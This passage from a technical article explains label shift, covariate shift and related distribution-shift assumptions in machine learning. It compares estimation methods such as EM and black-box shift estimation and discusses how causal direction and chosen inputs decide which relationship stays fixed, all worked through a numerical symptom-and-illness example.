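The developer usually doesn't know q(y) and can infer it from unlabelled deployment inputs only by making an assumption. In the example, half of the deployment patients have the symptom. This means 16.7% of all deployment patients are ill if P(Y|X) is fixed, but 50% are ill if P(X|Y) is fixed. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a related general result. Without a restriction on P(Y|X) in deployment, training data and unlabelled inputs do not determine how a model's scores are distributed within each class. Covariate shift and label shift each impose such a restriction.

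For label shift, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), proposed a method based on expectation–maximisation (EM), a general technique for estimation with missing data. Here the missing data are the deployment labels. The method starts from the training frequencies and repeats two steps:

1. Correct every deployment case's probabilities with the formula above, using the current estimate of q(y).
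2. Average the corrected probabilities over all deployment cases, and use the result as the new estimate of q(y).

In the example, the estimated share of ill patients starts at 10% and rises to 16.7%, 24.7%, 32.1% and 38.0% over the first four rounds. It is about 49% after ten rounds and converges to 50%. The first round gives the same 16.7% as the estimate under covariate shift because averaging the original probabilities assumes that P(Y|X) hasn't changed.

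Each round makes the observed deployment inputs more probable under the estimated frequencies. With P(X|Y) fixed, the logarithm of this probability is a concave function of the frequencies, so any local maximum is also a global maximum. This addresses the warning by Saerens and colleagues that the procedure could stop at a local maximum.

They tested the method on artificial data with 20 input variables. They trained a small neural network on 500 cases of each of two classes and applied it to test sets of 1,000 cases in which the first class made up between 10% and 90%. When the true share was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% on average over ten runs, while an older method based on the confusion matrix estimated 18.1%. The EM correction raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%. Correcting with the true share would have given 94.0%, so EM's error of almost five points in the estimated share lowered accuracy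 by only 0.4 points.

### Black-box shift estimation

The confusion-matrix method comes from epidemiology. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, developed it for modern machine learning and proved error bounds. They call it black-box shift estimation because it needs only a model's predictions and works even if the model is biased or its probabilities are wrong.

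A model's prediction ŷ depends only on x. If P(X|Y) is fixed, the model therefore predicts "ill" for the same share of ill patients as before, and for the same share of healthy ones. The overall rate of each prediction changes only because the mix of ill and healthy patients changes:

$$q(\hat y) = \sum_y p(\hat y, y)\, w(y), \qquad w(y)=\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

The developer can measure p(ŷ, y) on labelled training cases that were not used to fit the model, and q(ŷ) on unlabelled deployment cases. For the rule "ill if symptom", the equations are

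$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.08 & 0.18\\ 0.02 & 0.72\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} w_{\text{ill}}\\ w_{\text{healthy}}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\ 0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The rows stand for the predictions "ill" and "healthy", and the columns for whether the patient is actually ill or healthy. The entry 0.18 is the share of all training patients who are healthy but have the symptom. The solution is w_ill = 5 and w_healthy = 0.56, the two ratios from the correction above. Multiplying these weights by the training frequencies gives 50% ill and 50% healthy.

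The rule "always healthy" doesn't work here, although it is optimal in training. It never predicts "ill", so the first row of its matrix is all zeros and the matrix is singular. The only remaining equation, 0.1·w_ill + 0.9·w_healthy = 1, holds for every possible share of ill patients. The predictions are the same whether nobody is ill or everybody is, so they contain no information about prevalence.

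Lipton and colleagues suggest three remedies for singular matrices. The best one here is to use the model's predicted probabilities instead of its yes-or-no predictions. In training, the average predicted probability of illness is 25.2% among ill patients and 8.3% among healthy ones. In deployment, the average over all patients is 16.7%, halfway between the two, so half the patients are ill. The second remedy is to merge classes that the model can't distinguish, but with only two classes this leaves nothing to estimate. The third is to use a pseudo-inverse, which picks the smallest weights that satisfy the equations. For "always healthy", the estimated share of ill patients would be 1.2% whatever the deployment data were.

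A matrix can also be nearly singular. With two classes, the solution of the equations is

$$\hat\pi = \frac{r - \text{fpr}}{\text{tpr}-\text{fpr}}$$

where r is the share of deployment patients with a positive prediction, tpr the share of ill patients with one and fpr the share of healthy patients with one. For "ill if symptom" the denominator is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. With 500 deployment patients, r has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, which makes 3.7 points for the estimated prevalence. If the symptom occurred in 55% of the ill and 45% of the healthy, the denominator would be 0.1 and the standard error 22 points. Errors in the matrix itself also grow when one inverts it, as *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) points out. Lipton and colleagues recommend choosing the model whose matrix is furthest from singular, and collecting equal numbers of each class for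 training if possible.

No method can estimate the class frequencies unless the distributions P(X|Y) for the different classes are linearly independent (Lecestre, 2025, *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*). Two distributions only need to differ, but with three or more, none may be a linear combination of the others. If patients with a third disease looked exactly like an equal mix of flu and cold patients, one could not tell an increase in that disease from equal increases in flu and colds.

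### Which method estimates better

EM treats the model's outputs as true probabilities, so it needs a calibrated model, whose outputs match the actual frequencies. Suppose the model in the example overstates the risk for patients with the symptom and outputs 50% instead of 31%. EM then converges to 60% ill instead of 50%. Black-box shift estimation still gives 50%, because it uses labelled cases to measure the model's outputs for each class. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) makes the same comparison in general terms.

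Developers can calibrate a model on held-out training data before they run EM. According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026), EM with a suitable calibration method has consistently done better than the confusion-matrix methods. The paper proposes a method that needs less calibration. It starts from the class shares among the cases where the model is most confident. Then it goes through the remaining cases in order of confidence, corrects the model's prediction for each one with the current shares and adds the most likely label to the count. The paper reports that this method consistently beat EM on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard collections of small images.

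This approach suits models that are nearly always right. In the symptom example, the original model gives every patient a higher probability of being healthy than ill, so counting the most likely labels would find no ill patients, even after their share had risen to half. Small image collections are also a limited test. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) reports that researchers have mostly evaluated existing techniques on relatively small data sets and have rarely considered training data with classes of unequal size.

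*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) found that, in a simulation with perfectly calibrated probabilities, EM's estimate was almost as accurate as counting the true labels in the sample. The estimate got steadily worse the more often the true label was missing from the candidates.

González and colleagues compared the methods on Amazon reviews of books and electronics. They trained a classifier on 5,000 reviews and estimated the share of positive reviews in samples of 500. When this share differed by 50 percentage points between training and deployment, counting the positive predictions was off by about 17 points on average. The confusion-matrix method was off by about 9 points with yes-or-no predictions and about 4 with probabilities, and EM was off by less than 3. The yes-or-no version did worst when one class made up only 2% of the training reviews, which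 was too few to measure the error rates well.

### When P(X|Y) changes too

All of these methods rely on a fixed P(X|Y). To see what happens when it changes, González and colleagues also changed the mix of books and electronics between training and deployment. Positive reviews of books use different words from positive reviews of electronics, so P(X|Y) changes with the mix. In the table, half of the training reviews are positive. Each cell gives the average error in percentage points, first for counting predictions and then for EM.

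| Positive reviews in deployment | Same mix | Share of books 50 points higher | Training on electronics only, deployment on books only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7.7 / 1.5 | 7.0 / 2.4 | 2.9 / 13.3 |
| 50% | 1.4 / 1.5 | 2.1 / 3.0 | 10.7 / 20.0 |
| 75% | 6.8 / 1.5 | 9.3 / 3.1 | 23.1 / 23.6 |

EM stays quite accurate when the mix changes moderately. When the products change completely, it is no better than counting and often much worse. In the middle row, the share of positive reviews has not changed, but EM is off by 20 points because it fits the unfamiliar scores by changing its estimate of that share. Counting's 2.9-point error is probably luck, since the classifier seems to label too many book reviews negative, which does little harm when most of them are negative anyway.

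Lipton and colleagues recommended their correction as one of the first things to try even if the label-shift assumption doesn't hold. These results support that advice for modest violations but not for large ones. González and colleagues conclude from another experiment, in which only the makeup of the positive reviews changed, that the more sophisticated corrections can do harm.

### A fixed rule that withstands label shift

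EM and black-box shift estimation adapt a model to its new circumstances. For a model that nobody changes, one can say exactly when its accuracy withstands label shift. If π is the share of ill patients, a rule's accuracy is

$$A(\pi) = \pi\cdot\text{sensitivity} + (1-\pi)\cdot\text{specificity}$$

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients the rule classifies correctly, and specificity is the same share among healthy patients. Both stay fixed under label shift, so accuracy is linear in π, with slope equal to sensitivity minus specificity. Accuracy is constant exactly when the two rates are equal, as with the rule "ill if symptom", where both are 80%.

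With a tolerance α, sensitivity and specificity only have to be close. If π starts at 10%, it can move by at most 90 percentage points, so accuracy changes by at most 0.9 times the difference between sensitivity and specificity. With a tolerance of 5 points, a rule is therefore robust to every possible label shift if the two differ by no more than about 5.6 points. With more than two classes, accuracy stays constant under every label shift only if the rule is right equally often in each class. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere note that the lowest accuracy any label shift can cause is the rule's accuracy on its worst class.

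For other losses, the average loss must be the same in each class. If missing an ill patient is five times as bad as a false alarm, the fraction of ill patients the rule misses must be one-fifth of the fraction of healthy patients it flags as ill.

The equal-error condition is closely related to the minimax rule, the rule with the highest worst-case accuracy over all values of π. A rule's worst-case accuracy is the lower of its sensitivity and specificity. Saerens and colleagues mention the minimax rule as an alternative to estimating the new frequencies, and describe it as the optimal rule for the least favourable frequencies. In the symptom example, those are 50% ill and 50% healthy. At π = 50%, "ill if symptom" is optimal with 80% accuracy, so no rule can have a worst-case accuracy above 80%. "Ill if symptom" is right 80% of the time at every π, so it is the minimax rule.

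The robust rule, "ill if symptom", is 10 percentage points less accurate in training than "always healthy". This gap depends on how common illness was among the training patients. If between 20% and 80% of them had been ill, "ill if symptom" would have been optimal in training too.

With a continuous test result, a clinic can choose any threshold and trade sensitivity against specificity. Suppose results are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for healthy patients and 2 for ill ones. If 10% are ill, the optimal threshold is 2.1, which gives a sensitivity of 46% and a specificity of 98%. The minimax threshold is 1, where both are 84%. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

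| Share of patients who are ill | Threshold fixed at 2.1 | Threshold fixed at 1 | Threshold adjusted to the true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.0 | 84.1 | 93.0 |
| 50% | 72.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| 90% | 51.3 | 84.1 | 93.0 |

Adjusting the threshold is at least as good as either fixed rule in every row, but the clinic needs to know the new share, or have enough new patients to estimate it. The minimax rule works from the first patient, but it lowers accuracy by 8.9 points if nothing changes. That is a large loss for protection against a disease rate of 90% that may never occur. If the clinic is sure that the share will stay between 10% and 30%, it can use the optimal threshold for 30%, about 1.42. Accuracy is then 90.2% in training and never below 86.1% in that range, so the loss if nothing changes falls to 2.8 points.

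The experiment by Saerens and colleagues shows the same pattern. Their network learned from equal numbers of both classes and had similar error rates for each. Without correction, its accuracy stayed between 87.0% and 90.4% at all nine class frequencies. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the network was robust to label shift in Freiesleben and Grote's sense, but adapting it still improved it when one class was rare.

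Both approaches need a fixed relationship. Sensitivity and specificity stay the same only because P(X|Y) does, so robustness to label shift requires a fixed P(X|Y) instead of a fixed P(Y|X). This is compatible with Freiesleben and Grote's view, since they conclude only that P(Y|X) may change.

### Why transforming the inputs is not enough

Another common approach to distribution shift is to train a network that turns each input x into a representation z = g(x), so that training and deployment cases look alike, and then train a classifier on z. Luo and Ren (2024) prove in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* that if P(Y) differs between training and deployment, no transformation g can make the joint distribution of z and Y the same in both. This is because the joint distribution determines P(Y), which g can't change because it transforms only the inputs.

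Some methods make the distribution of a representation Z of the inputs, P(Z), the same in training and deployment. Under label shift, this causes errors even if the original inputs separate the classes perfectly. Suppose 10% of training patients and 50% of deployment patients are ill. If P(Z) is the same for both groups, any classifier that uses only Z predicts "ill" equally often in both. If it predicts "ill" for 10% of patients, at least 40% of all deployment patients are ill but missed. If it predicts "ill" for 50%, at least 40% of all training patients get a false alarm. At any prediction rate, the training and deployment error rates add up to at least 40%.

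Other methods try to make P(Z|Y) the same across domains. Luo and Ren show that no representation can keep both P(Z) and P(Z|Y) fixed under label shift if the distributions of z for each class are linearly independent. With two classes, this condition fails only if z contains no information about the class.

Matching P(Z|Y) between training and deployment is still worthwhile. If the classes don't overlap in the representation Z, some classifier makes no errors in either setting. If they do overlap, the developer also has to weight the training cases by q(y)/p(y). With the correct weights, the weighted training error equals the deployment error. But without deployment labels, the developer can't check directly whether P(Z|Y) matches.

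Luo and Ren describe every transformation as error-prone under label shift, which is a stronger claim than their impossibility result supports. That result is about distributions, and a model can be equally accurate under two different distributions. For example, the rule "ill if symptom" is right for 80% of patients both before and after the label shift, without any transformation.

### Shifts in the labels and a few inputs

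Label shift is a strong assumption when X contains many variables, since the distribution of every one of them within each class has to stay the same. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, relax it. Under what they call sparse joint shift, the label and a few of the inputs may change together in any way, and only the distribution of the remaining inputs has to stay fixed:

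$$q(x_{\text{rest}} \mid x_{\text{few}},\, y) = p(x_{\text{rest}} \mid x_{\text{few}},\, y)$$

This kind of shift is ordinary label shift if the first group contains no inputs. It also includes covariate shifts that come from a change in only a few inputs. Chen and colleagues give the example of a company that predicts which customers will leave. Two years later, more customers leave in some states and fewer in others, but the other characteristics of customers who leave in a given state are distributed as before.

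The same could happen in the symptom example. Suppose half the patients live in the north and half in the south, and 10% are ill in each district in training. In deployment, 50% are ill in the north and 5% in the south, or 27.5% overall. If the developer applies a single label-shift correction to everyone, every patient with the symptom gets a 60% probability of illness. The true probabilities are 80% in the north and 17% in the south, so the correction gives the wrong prediction for southern patients with the symptom.

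If the developer knew that the district was the input that had shifted, running EM separately in each district would be enough. Chen and colleagues propose a method for developers who don't know which inputs have shifted. It weights the training data so that the inputs resemble the deployment inputs as closely as possible, using weights that depend only on the label and at most m inputs. It then uses the weights to estimate the model's accuracy in deployment and identifies the inputs that have shifted. On data sets with natural shifts, Chen and colleagues report errors in the estimated accuracy up to 66% lower than with standard approaches.

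The unlabelled inputs determine the answer only if the inputs that stay fixed still distinguish the classes after the developer sets aside both the inputs that shifted and any others that might have shifted instead. With up to m shifted inputs, the developer therefore needs at least 2m + 1 inputs. The district and a single symptom are not enough, because the symptom could be the input that shifted along with the label. Adding a second symptom can determine the answer if it distinguishes ill from healthy patients among those with the same district and first symptom.

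The conditional shift studied in *A generalized approach to label shift* is a special case of sparse joint shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) examines a different relaxation, in which the ratio of deployment to training probability is the product of a factor that depends only on the inputs and a factor that depends only on the label. This relaxation also covers both covariate shift and label shift, and Tasche extends the EM method to targets that are not categories. But the relaxation excludes the example with the two districts, because it would require the ratio for ill patients to be the same multiple of the ratio for healthy patients in both. In the example, that multiple is 9 in the north and about half in the south.

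## Telling which relationship has changed

The corrections for covariate shift and label shift rest on different assumptions and can lead to opposite diagnoses for the same patient. A developer therefore has to work out which relationship has stayed fixed, which is easy to get wrong. Freiesleben and Grote illustrate label shift with a model trained on data from 2020 to predict COVID-19 from symptoms such as dry cough, fever and loss of smell. By the end of 2022, the virus had mutated several times, and dry cough and loss of smell had become less common among infected people.

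This changes P(X|Y), so it isn't label shift in the standard sense. In the symptom example, where 10% of patients are ill, suppose a new variant lowers the symptom's frequency among the ill from 80% to 40% and leaves it at 20% among the healthy. Of 1,000 patients, 40 ill and 180 healthy people now have the symptom, so P(ill | symptom) falls from 31% to 18%. Of the 780 patients without the symptom, 60 are ill, so P(ill | no symptom) rises from 2.7% to 7.7%. Since P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) have both changed, this is concept shift. Freiesleben and Grote use a looser sense of label shift, which requires only a change in P(Y). The example doesn't meet that definition either, because the share of patients who are ill stays at 10%, although the real infection rate surely changed between 2020 and 2022 too.

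A clinic that wrongly assumed label shift would misjudge its patients' risk of illness. After the share of patients with the symptom fell from 26% to 22%, black-box shift estimation would put the share who are ill at only 3.3%, when it is still 10%. The usual correction would then give a patient without the symptom a probability of illness below 1%, instead of 7.7%.

Freiesleben and Grote's distinction between extrapolation and robustness survives, because the new variant also changes P(Y|X) and a model can be robust to it. The rule "ill if symptom" is now right for 40 ill and 720 healthy patients, so its accuracy falls from 80% to 76%, which is within the 5-point tolerance. (This depends on illness being rare. If half the patients were ill, the same variant would lower the rule's accuracy from 80% to 60%.)

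Grote and colleagues use the same case in their later review, but they list it under natural distribution shifts, which result from changing background conditions, and don't call it label shift. They correctly observe that many of the early symptoms lost their predictive value, which is a claim about P(Y|X). Their categories describe where a problem comes from, such as a changing environment, the model's own influence on people or a deliberate attack, so Grote and colleagues can classify the case without deciding which conditional distribution stayed fixed.

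### Causes and effects

Without labels from deployment, a developer has to rely on knowledge of how the data arise. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2011), in *Robust Learning via Cause-Effect Models*, proposed using the direction of causation. They write an effect E as a function of its cause C and some independent noise N:

$$E = \varphi(C, N)$$

The function φ and the noise together determine P(E|C), which is called the mechanism. The mechanism and P(C) are assumed to contain no information about each other, so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. The same independence usually fails between P(E) and P(C|E), because both depend on the mechanism.

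For prediction this gives a simple rule:

- If X causes Y, the mechanism is P(Y|X), and one should expect it to survive a change in P(X). This is covariate shift.
- If Y causes X, the mechanism is P(X|Y), and one should expect it to survive a change in P(Y). This is label shift, and Bayes' rule gives the new P(Y|X).

Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate the first case with a model that uses a genomic sequence to predict how a cell will splice it. The sequences differ between species, but the splicing machinery may well be the same. They call the second case anticausal prediction and think it occurs throughout machine learning.

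The causal direction also affects whether extra unlabelled inputs from the training distribution can help. If X causes Y, P(X) contains no information about P(Y|X), so these inputs can't improve the estimate of P(Y|X). If Y causes X, they may help. For example, if the inputs form two clusters, each cluster probably belongs to one class.

Data can sometimes show which of two variables causes the other. If the effect is a function of the cause plus independent noise, a model of this form generally fits only from cause to effect. Exceptions include a linear function with normally distributed noise. The method also assumes that one of the two variables causes the other.

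### Disease, spam and images

A disease causes its symptoms, so label shift is a reasonable assumption when the same virus infects more people in a cold winter. Label shift fails to describe a new variant that spreads faster and causes different symptoms, because P(Y) and P(X|Y) change together. Under the independence assumption this joint change would be a coincidence, but here the same mutation causes both changes.

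With spam, someone decides to send an advertisement and then writes the text, so the label causes the input. If the same spammers send twice as many messages, the average spam message should look much as it did before. But spammers who notice that a filter blocks a certain word will stop using it, which changes P(X|Y).

Schölkopf and colleagues use the example of handwritten digits. A person's intention to write a 7 produces the hand movements that produce the image. Suppose an ambiguous shape makes up the same share of all 1s as of all 7s. Where the two digits are equally common, the shape is a 7 half the time. In a document with nine 1s for every 7, it is a 7 only 10% of the time. P(Y|X) therefore differs between the two cases even though P(X|Y) is the same.

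Many image labels, however, come from people who look at the picture. The image then causes the label, and someone who sees only an ambiguous shape will give it the same label regardless of which document it came from. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) similarly attributes the prevalence of covariate shift in computer vision to high-quality human labels being consistent across images. So the causal direction can depend on whether Y stands for what the writer intended or what a reader sees. Likewise, a message causes its spam label if the label records whether recipients reported it.

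### When the causal direction is not enough

Schölkopf and colleagues restrict their analysis to two variables with no hidden common cause. If there is a common cause, both conditionals can change. For example, smoking stains people's fingers and causes lung disease, but neither of these effects causes the other. Suppose half the population smokes, 80% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have stained fingers, and 20% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers have the disease. Then 18% of people with stained fingers have the disease, and 74% of people with the disease have stained fingers. If the share of smokers falls to 10%, these figures drop to 10% and 47%, even though smoking's effects on each person haven't changed.

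The way people enter a data set can also determine the type of shift, whatever the causal direction. Suppose the clinic in the symptom example turns away patients without the symptom at random until half of its patients have it. The clinic selects only on the symptom, X, so P(ill | symptom) stays at 31% and P(ill | no symptom) at 2.7%. This is covariate shift, even though the disease, Y, causes the symptom. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, mentions sample selection as the most important situation in which covariate shift can be forced.

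The opposite happens in a case-control study of smoking and lung disease. Smoking causes the disease, but the researchers recruit fixed numbers of people with and without it. Because they select only on disease status (Y), P(X|Y) is the same as in the population, but P(Y|X) is not. If a hospital admits people based on both their symptoms and their test results, both distributions may differ from those in the population.

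Most real models use both causes and effects of the target. For example, age affects the risk of a disease, and the disease causes a cough. If only the age mix changes, P(Y|X) stays fixed for a model that uses both age and cough. If a vaccination campaign protects mainly older people, both P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) change. People of a given age still cough as often as before, both with the disease and without it, which makes this a sparse joint shift. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (Tasche, 2023) gives a similar example of an infection test whose sensitivity and specificity differ between two populations but are the same within each group of people of similar age and the same gender.

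### Why unlabelled data cannot settle it

Suppose a clinic knows only that 50% of its deployment patients have the symptom, up from 26% in training. Here are three explanations:

| What happened | Patients who are ill | P(symptom \| ill) | P(symptom \| healthy) | P(ill \| symptom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic turned away patients without the symptom (covariate shift) | 16.7% | 92% | 42% | 31% |
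| The disease spread (label shift) | 50% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| A cold gave healthy people the same symptom (concept shift) | 10% | 80% | 47% | 16% |

All three explanations produce the same unlabelled data, but a patient with the symptom is probably ill under the second and probably healthy under the other two. Recording a million more patients without diagnosing them would only confirm that half have the symptom.

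Tasche states the general point that unlabelled data can't distinguish two joint distributions of inputs and labels if both have the same distribution of inputs. Multiplying the input distribution q(x) by any conditional probabilities q(y|x) gives a joint distribution that fits the observed inputs perfectly.

A natural idea is to assume something broad enough to include both covariate shift and label shift, and let the data decide. Factorizable joint shift, introduced above, does cover both. With two classes, it means that the odds of illness change by the same factor k for every patient:

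$$\frac{q(\text{ill}\mid x)}{q(\text{healthy}\mid x)} = k\,\frac{p(\text{ill}\mid x)}{p(\text{healthy}\mid x)}$$

With k = 1 this is covariate shift, and in the example 16.7% of patients are ill. With k = 9 it is label shift, and 50% are ill. Other values of k give other shares, such as 6% for k = 0.3, 32% for k = 3 and 86% for k = 100. All of these shares fit a symptom frequency of 50%. Tasche notes that with two classes there is always a k to fit any given share of ill patients, so the assumption can't be used to estimate that share without further constraints.

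If the share of deployment patients who are ill is known from another source, it determines k. For example, if a survey with blood tests showed that the share was 30%, k would have to be about 2.6, and a patient with the symptom would have a 53% probability of being ill. This calculation still assumes that k is the same for everyone, which is false in the cold example.

Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out label shift. Under label shift, P(X|Y) is fixed, so the share of patients with the symptom must lie between 20%, if everyone is healthy, and 80%, if everyone is ill. A share of 90% would rule it out. Covariate shift is compatible with any share, so unlabelled data from within the training support cannot rule it out.

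Tasche also suggests estimating the share of ill patients separately in each age group or district, then comparing the combined result with a single estimate for everyone. Under label shift, the two must agree apart from sampling error. A larger difference rules out label shift, but agreement doesn't confirm it. In the earlier example with two districts, where 50% of northern and 5% of southern patients were ill, both calculations give 27.5%, although label shift does not hold.

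With stronger assumptions, unlabelled inputs can reveal which relationship has changed. Schölkopf and colleagues consider the case in which the input is a function of the label plus normally distributed noise. Suppose a blood reading averages 0 in healthy people and 4 in ill people, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. In training, 90% of the readings are scattered around 0 and 10% around 4, whereas in deployment half are scattered around each value. Suppose also that only one of P(Y) and P(X|Y) has changed and that the readings still follow such a model. Then P(Y) must have changed, because a change in the function or the noise could move or widen the two groups of readings but not make them equal in size.

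This conclusion depends on the assumptions. Suppose 40 of every 90 healthy people catch a different disease that raises the reading by 4. The readings would look exactly the same, but only 10% of people would have the disease the model is supposed to detect.

### What a few labels can do

A few labelled deployment cases are often enough to distinguish between two specific explanations. Suppose the clinic tests ten random patients with the symptom. On average, about three will be ill under covariate shift and eight under label shift. If the clinic concludes label shift when at least six are ill, and covariate shift otherwise, it will be wrong about 5% of the time under covariate shift and about 3% of the time under label shift. But ten patients are too few to distinguish covariate shift from the cold, under which between one and two would be ill on average.

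*A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) presents DetectShift, a more general method that tests separately for changes in P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y), P(Y|X) and the joint distribution. The test statistics are of the same kind, so users can compare the sizes of the changes. The method works for classification and regression, and for tables, text and images.

Failing to detect a change in P(Y|X) is evidence that nothing changed only if there were enough labels to detect a change. With a very large sample, a test can detect a change too small to affect any prediction. To assess robustness, one needs to know whether the change exceeds the tolerance, not just whether it differs from zero.

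### The answer depends on which inputs one records

Suppose 5% of younger patients and 55% of older ones are ill. In both age groups, 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones have the symptom. In training, 10% of patients are older, and in deployment 90% are.

| | Training | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who are ill | 10% | 50% |
| P(ill \| symptom) | 31% | 80% |
| P(ill \| symptom, younger) | 17% | 17% |
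| P(ill \| symptom, older) | 83% | 83% |
| P(symptom \| ill) | 80% | 80% |
| P(older \| ill) | 55% | 99% |

If a developer uses both age and the symptom as inputs, the change is a covariate shift, because the probability of illness is the same as before for every combination of the two. It isn't a label shift, because ill patients are now much older. If the developer uses only the symptom, the change is a label shift with the same numbers as in the original symptom example, and P(Y|X) changes a lot.

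By Freiesleben and Grote's criterion, predicting illness in the older population is therefore extrapolation for the first developer but not for the second, even though the patients and the disease are the same. Anyone who claims that a problem involves extrapolation has to specify the inputs, just as anyone who claims robustness has to specify the target and the domain.

Tasche studies this problem in general. Label shift survives any reduction of the inputs. If the ill have the same distribution of age, temperature and cough as before, they also have the same distribution of cough alone. Covariate shift doesn't generally survive, and Tasche proves exactly when it does. Let T(X) be the reduced inputs. They preserve covariate shift for every deployment distribution within the training support if and only if

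$$p(y \mid T(x)) = p(y \mid x)$$

for almost all x in training. In other words, the inputs that the developer discards must add nothing to the prediction. Age fails this test because older patients with the symptom are far more likely to be ill than younger ones. A reduction that fails it may still preserve covariate shift for particular deployment distributions, for example if the age mix happens not to change.

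An extreme case is a model whose only remaining input is unrelated to the disease, such as the last digit of a phone number. P(Y|X) then equals the prevalence, so it changes whenever the prevalence does, even if the discarded inputs would have fully explained the change.

The theorem rules out estimating how many deployment patients are ill under covariate shift by measuring what fraction of each predicted group is ill in training and applying these fractions to the groups in deployment. Under label shift, by contrast, it is enough to know how often a classifier predicts "ill" for each class. Tasche tests the covariate shift method on an example in which 30% of training patients are ill, and a test result averages 0 for the healthy and 1.5 for the ill, with a standard deviation of 1. In deployment, the results are normally distributed around 2.5, and P(Y|X) is unchanged.

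The true share of ill patients in deployment is then about 76%. If the classifier predicts "ill" for every result above 0.75, the shortcut gives only 56%, and no other threshold gives more than about 65%. Patients with a result of 4 are more likely to be ill than those with a result of 1, but the classifier puts them in the same group, and deployment has many more patients with a result of 4. Averaging the exact probabilities over all patients would give the right answer, because those probabilities keep all the information about the disease that is in the test result.

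The same applies to representations learned by a neural network. Tasche discusses an earlier claim that a transformation preserves covariate shift in general only if it is invertible, which would exclude almost every useful representation. The theorem is less strict, since a representation may discard anything that doesn't affect the probability of the label. This condition is still demanding, and a developer can't assume it holds just because the original inputs satisfied covariate shift.

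Adding inputs has the reverse effect. In the table, when age is added to the symptom, covariate shift holds again and label shift no longer does. But adding an input can also make P(Y|X) change where it was fixed before, as may happen if the developer adds a hospital's internal billing code whose meaning changes from year to year.

### Labels that the input determines

When the input determines the label, a change in prevalence can be both covariate shift and label shift, as in the example by González and colleagues. Suppose a blood reading is always below 1 in healthy people and always above 1 in ill people. The disease then becomes more common, but the distribution of readings within each group stays the same.

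In this situation a developer doesn't need to know which of the two assumptions is correct. The label-shift correction leaves probabilities of 0 and 1 unchanged, and both ways of estimating the prevalence amount to counting readings above 1.

Tasche points out that when the inputs determine the label, every deployment distribution counts as covariate shift, even if P(Y) changes. The same holds if P(X|Y) changes, for example because ill people's readings rise from about 2 to about 5. The set 𝒞_p therefore contains every possible deployment distribution, and Freiesleben and Grote's distinction no longer separates extrapolation from robustness to distribution changes. It would do so again only if the rule linking inputs to labels changed, for example if doctors decided to diagnose the disease from a reading of 0.8.

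X rarely determines the label completely, but the closer it comes, the less a given label shift can change P(Y|X). Suppose the odds of illness fall by a factor of nine for every patient. A probability of 31% falls to 4.7%, but a probability of 99.9% falls only to 99.1%. This may be another reason why changes in P(Y|X) attract less attention in image recognition than in medicine or economics. A clear photograph usually leaves little doubt about the object it shows, while recorded facts about a person leave a lot of doubt about the label.

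### Measuring how often P(Y|X) moves

With labelled data from both distributions, one can check directly whether P(Y|X) has moved. For a single yes-or-no symptom this is simple, but with dozens of inputs hardly any two patients have the same x. One alternative is to measure the effect on a model's error. Let r_p(x) and r_q(x) be the expected loss of a model f on input x in training and deployment. Then the change in its error splits into two parts:

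$$R_q(f)-R_p(f)=\sum_x \big(q(x)-p(x)\big)\,r_p(x)\;+\;\sum_x q(x)\,\big(r_q(x)-r_p(x)\big)$$

The first sum is the effect of the changed inputs, and the second is the effect of the changed P(Y|X). When the share of ill patients in the symptom example rises from 10% to 50% through label shift, the error rate of a classifier that always predicts "healthy" rises by 40 percentage points. The formula attributes 6.7 of those points to the changed inputs and 33.3 to the changed P(Y|X).

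However, the split isn't unique, because one could just as well use r_q(x) in the first sum and p(x) in the second, which gives 14.4 and 25.6 points. The result also depends on the model. For "ill if symptom", the changed inputs add 16 points to the error and the changed P(Y|X) removes 16, so the error stays the same. A researcher who looked only for models that got worse would miss this case, even though P(ill | symptom) rose from 31% to 80%.

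Another option is to compare the model's error on deployment data with that of the best model that could be trained on that data. A much higher error suggests that P(Y|X) has changed, but this comparison is reliable only if the models can represent the true relationship. In the earlier example of fitting a straight line to y = x², the original line's deployment error was two-thirds higher than the best line's, although P(Y|X) was fixed.

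The strongest evidence that P(Y|X) changes frequently comes from tabular data. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined natural shifts in five data sets with 86,000 model configurations. They classed 80% of 169 pairs of training and deployment populations as suffering mainly from changes in P(Y|X). They argue that earlier benchmarks implicitly focused on covariate shift, so findings about which algorithms perform well may not hold when P(Y|X) changes.

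The 80% is the share of pairs in which P(Y|X) mattered most, not the share in which it changed at all. It also doesn't distinguish concept shift from label shift, since both change P(Y|X), so label-shift methods might be able to correct some of these changes from unlabelled inputs. Five data sets are also a small sample of the problems people use machine learning for, however many models one trains on them.

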